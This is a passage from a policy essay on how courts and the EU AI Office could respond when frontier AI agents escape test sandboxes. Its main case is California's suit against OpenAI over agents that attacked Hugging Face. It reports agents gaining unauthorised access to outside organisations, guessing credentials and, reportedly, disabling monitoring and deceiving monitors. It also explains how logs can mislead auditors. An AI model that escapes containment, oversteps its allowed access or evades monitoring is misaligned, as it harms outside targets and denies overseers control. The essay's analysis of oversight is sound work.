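He also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the violations. Those profits are hard to identify because OpenAI is losing money overall and received no revenue from its agents' escape. Its clearest gain from careless testing is the money and time it saved by not isolating and monitoring its agents properly. Those savings may be small compared with the danger.

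So the orders Bonta wants matter most. An injunction would forbid the practices, and an abatement order would require OpenAI to remove the nuisance. Abatement can be expensive. In one California case, a trial court ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead paint from homes. They settled for $305 million, 19 years after the case began. A frontier developer would release many generations of models in that time, so Bonta would need a much faster result, probably through a preliminary injunction or a settlement.

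An injunction also needs a penalty behind it. Under California's Business and Professions Code, a company that intentionally violates an injunction against unfair competition can owe up to $6,000 for each day of a continuing violation. That is about $2.2 million a year, a negligible amount for OpenAI. Contempt of court is a stronger threat, because a judge can jail managers who refuse to do what the court ordered and hold them until they do it.

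The wording of the order would decide how much it achieves. A judge could not easily enforce a duty to have "adequate safeguards", because OpenAI and Bonta would disagree about what is adequate. A more specific order could require OpenAI to:

- run hacking tests only on machines with no route to the internet
- have someone watch each test who can stop it within minutes
- tell the victim and the attorney general about an escape within a fixed number of hours
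- give a court-appointed monitor access to the complete logs

OpenAI has said it is already building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. An order would partly require what the company has already begun, as with Rite Aid and Clearview. It would still be useful, because OpenAI could otherwise drop these measures the next time they delayed an important model.

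### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that Bonta was singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

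Other developers have had similar incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). Google said the model had guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test.

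This is a weak defence against the accusation that OpenAI misled people, because a company is responsible for its own promises. It is a better argument about the remedy, because an injunction would bind only OpenAI. If it added two weeks of work to each new model, competitors with the same problem would gain two weeks on OpenAI without becoming any safer. They might copy the safeguards to avoid being sued, but a rule for all developers would be more reliable.

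The court has not ruled on any of the allegations, and no further step in the case had become public by early December. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, mostly over harm they attribute to conversations with ChatGPT. If several of them win, OpenAI could face overlapping orders from judges who know little about how it trains models, which would be a reason to settle with the states together.

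### What the EU can order

The EU does not have to go to court first. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control and cyber offence among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that become progressively more severe:

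1. The office can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and make the provider give them access.
3. It can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most extreme cases, it can make the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to get as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights and the computers that host it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track the evaluators, so that the provider can't see which questions they asked and train the model to pass.

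The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the AI Act. This power is important because the Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, and the whole case could take far longer.

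So far, the Commission has publicly used only the first of the three powers, starting with requests for information to more than 30 companies. The companies were in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, although some reports give 1 September, when the Commission discussed them publicly. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their duties to control large-scale risks.

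According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. It asked how many incidents the companies had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The European Commission's approach is much like the enforcement pyramid. The Commission describes informal technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. But it has also reminded developers of the top of the pyramid. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

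Christoph compares this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months but imposed no fines in the first year. He thinks the early cases still made platforms take the law more seriously. If so, AI developers may respond to a well-chosen investigation long before it leads to an order.

### Models that are not on the market

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and experts disagree about whether the EU's powers cover such models. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher, replied that the AI Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises doubts about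 whether the powers cover experimental models.

Both could be right, each about a different power. A developer may have a duty to test its models safely even before it sells them, and the Commission could then require better safeguards. But withdrawing or recalling a model that nobody outside the company uses would achieve nothing.

Remedies that work through the market have limited effect on models a developer uses internally. Bonta says the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on sale. Boone reports that, in early October, OpenAI said agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A sales ban would leave such agents running, and it might encourage a developer to keep its best model for its own research, where fewer outsiders would see what the model does.

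A California court is better placed than the European Commission to deal with developers' internal use of AI models, because OpenAI and many of its competitors are based in the state. A judge can order a company's managers to change how they test a model, even if the model is not for sale. The Commission can impose fines and threaten a developer's European sales, but it cannot inspect computers in San Francisco without the developer's cooperation.

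The Commission could bring a simple first case over a missing report. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report required by the AI Act after models escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code. It is much easier to prove that a report is missing than that a sandbox was inadequate. However, the AI Office had no enforcement powers before August, so OpenAI might dispute whether it can be punished for this failure.

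### Taking a whole model off the market

Withdrawal from the EU market could cost a developer more than the maximum fine. OpenAI's revenue is currently running at about $50 billion a year. If a fifth of that came from the EU, the company would earn about $27 million a day there, and losing 55 days of EU revenue would cost it as much as a fine of 3% of turnover. The loss would be smaller if the Commission withdrew only one model and customers moved to an older one.

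Withdrawing the model would also harm the developer's customers. A hospital that had built its appointment system on the model would have to replace it, although the hospital had done nothing wrong. If thousands of organisations depended on the model, their complaints could make the Commission reluctant to order its withdrawal. The developer would know this, so the threat of withdrawal is least convincing against companies whose models are most widely used.

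An authority can make a ban less disruptive by stopping sales to new customers first and giving existing ones a few months to switch. That delay makes sense when a developer has neglected its paperwork or testing, but not when its model is helping people attack hospitals now. To act quickly in an emergency, the authority would need to know in advance which customers could not do without the model for a day, and what they could use instead.

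A developer can also comply with a withdrawal order without fixing the underlying problem. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut down one model and are using another. If the same team built the new model and used the same faulty tests, the public would be no safer. An order should therefore cover later models until the developer corrects the practice that caused the problem.

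A recall, like a deletion order, does not reach copies of weights that a developer has already released. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. Few people could run their own copy, because even at half a byte per parameter the model would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people would have to use it through a hosting company, and an authority could order the large ones to stop offering it. This would reduce casual misuse, but not use by a government or a well-funded criminal group.

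An authority that wants to be able to recall a model therefore has to act before its release. The EU's interim measures allow this in urgent cases. For models that stay on the developer's computers, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down or shut off any model that cost at least $100 million to train. Such a switch only helps if somebody knows when to use it. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents in July, but it didn't know they were attacking Hugging Face.

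### Deleting a frontier model

Unlike a market withdrawal, a deletion order would cover a model that the developer only uses internally. It is also the most expensive order an authority could give. Suppose a model cost $2 billion to train and brings in $30 billion a year, and a replacement would take six months. The company could lose up to $15 billion in revenue while it waited, so the training cost greatly understates the potential loss. That loss could be far out of proportion to the violation if, for example, only a tiny amount of the model's data was unlawful.

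Deletion would also have been the wrong remedy for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI allegedly failed to isolate and monitor its agents properly. If a court had ordered the models deleted, OpenAI would still have had the data, code and staff to train similar ones, and could have tested them in the same sandbox. Investigators would have lost the best evidence of why the agents behaved as they did.

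Instead of ordering a developer to delete a model, a court could order it to lock the weights away and run the model only for supervised research. This would preserve the evidence and let the developer get the model back if it solved the problem. The court would need an expert to check that no other working copies remained, but deletion would require the same check.

Deletion seems easier to justify for an unreleased model that repeatedly escapes and that nobody can contain. No customers depend on it yet, and keeping the weights creates a risk that someone will steal them or restart the model. Even then, the authority would need good evidence that safer storage was impossible.

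### Restricting one capability or one use

Most objections to banning a whole model are weaker if the order covers only the dangerous part. The table compares four orders that an authority might consider after an incident like the one in July.

| Order | What could continue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the whole model | Use inside the company and sales in other countries | Customers lose lawful uses as well |
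| Block help with hacking | All other uses | Users may find ways around the block, and security staff lose a useful tool |
| Forbid sales to one type of customer | Sales to everybody else | Forbidden customers can buy through a vendor |
| Forbid internet access during risky tests | All sales and most research | The authority has to check inside the company |

The last order fits the facts best. Pandit suggested something similar to Soares, that regulators could restrict internet access until a developer addresses its safety problems. Hardly any customers would notice, the developer would keep its model, and the order would apply to unreleased models.

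The order would still need careful wording. If it covered "cybersecurity tests", it would not apply to an agent that broke out during an ordinary programming task. It could instead cover any experimental model that lacks the safeguards of the public version, whatever the purpose of the test. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some protections while it trains and experiments with models. Some agents have to learn to use websites, so the developer would need a list of approved sites or a realistic copy of the web. Both cost money and make the training less realistic, which is presumably why developers don't always use them.

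Blocking a capability is harder because the skills that let a model break into a network also help a security team find and repair weaknesses. A complete block would protect some targets from the model but leave others with more unrepaired flaws. Letting only verified security teams use these skills could be better, but somebody would have to verify the teams, and an employee could share the access. An authority would also have to keep testing the block, because a model that refuses a direct request for an attack may still provide it in harmless-looking pieces.

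Narrow orders can take more expertise to check than broad ones. Almost anyone can see whether a developer has stopped selling a model in Europe, but checking whether a sandbox is closed requires a specialist with access to the developer's systems.

A developer can help write the order by offering commitments to reduce a serious risk. Christoph explains that the Commission can make these commitments legally binding and close the matter. This could be much faster than a contested case, and the developer knows its own systems best. But it may offer only what it already planned to do, or promise something too vague to enforce. The Commission can reopen a case if the developer breaks its commitments, so it should insist on promises that an outsider can test, such as a maximum time between a model's escape and its shutdown.

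### Outside auditors

Outside audits of frontier developers are about to become more common in the United States. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed in September.

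These audits are therefore voluntary. A company that backed out would break a promise to the president, which might embarrass it but isn't illegal in itself. But if it kept telling customers that it had an independent auditor when it didn't, the FTC could probably treat that as deception.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so an auditor who starts in December may have to judge the controls against the company's own policies. PwC had the same problem in its early assessments of Facebook.

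California's SB 53 does not require an audit, and no official routinely checks whether a company follows its published framework. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits. SB 53 does protect employees who report certain dangers, so the state may still learn of a serious breach, but that depends on an employee choosing to report it.

The EU has stronger powers, but it also relies heavily on what companies tell it. According to Uuk, several European organisations warned EU leaders in an open letter that providers' most demanding obligations rest on self-declarations. The organisations want the EU to be able to verify such claims itself, including how much computing power a developer used and how its models performed in safety tests.

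An audit avoids several obstacles to a ban. Customers keep their service, nobody has to delete anything, and the auditor can examine models that the company uses only internally. The auditor can't recover weights the company has already released, but can check the company's tests before a release.

Frontier models create another problem for auditors, who normally assume that a company's logs record what happened. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models conceal misbehaviour and try to deceive their monitoring systems, and OpenAI has reported that agents could switch off monitoring. An auditor who read only such an agent's logs might see no misbehaviour because the agent had stopped the logging. The auditor would have to compare several independent records, such as network traffic, password use and complaints from outside organisations, and should also stage an escape to see whether the company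 notices.

Auditors' independence is harder to secure when few people have the skills to do the work. Many of the best-qualified auditors have probably worked for a frontier developer or hope to sell it other services. When the Commission appoints an evaluator, it has to consider any contracts the evaluator has had with the provider during at least the previous 12 months. It can also keep a standing list of experts, which would let it assign evaluators much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. Under the American arrangement, companies hire their own auditors.

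### Regulators with few experts

The AI Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web. If the unit split its staff equally among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and then among the four kinds of large-scale risk in the Commission's guidance, three people would cover each risk at each company. Agence Europe puts the number working on AI safety at 40 of the office's 140 staff. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

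The AI Office and national authorities can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, but advising the office is different from spending weeks examining a developer's systems. Before August, the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Developers must now give access if the Commission demands it, so the shortage of people will probably matter more than a lack of legal powers.

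Government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, have some of the missing expertise. But they generally have no enforcement powers, so they depend on developers to cooperate and on another body to act on what they find. A regulator could use their staff as evaluators, though developers might be less open with an institute if its findings could lead to orders against them.

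Authorities can also restrict the developer until uncertainty is resolved, as the FTC proposed to do in 2023 by holding back Meta's new products. A court could forbid OpenAI to run another hacking test until an independent auditor had tried and failed to break out of the sandbox. OpenAI would then want a quick audit and have a reason to provide complete information. It would also have a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor, so the court should choose the auditor.
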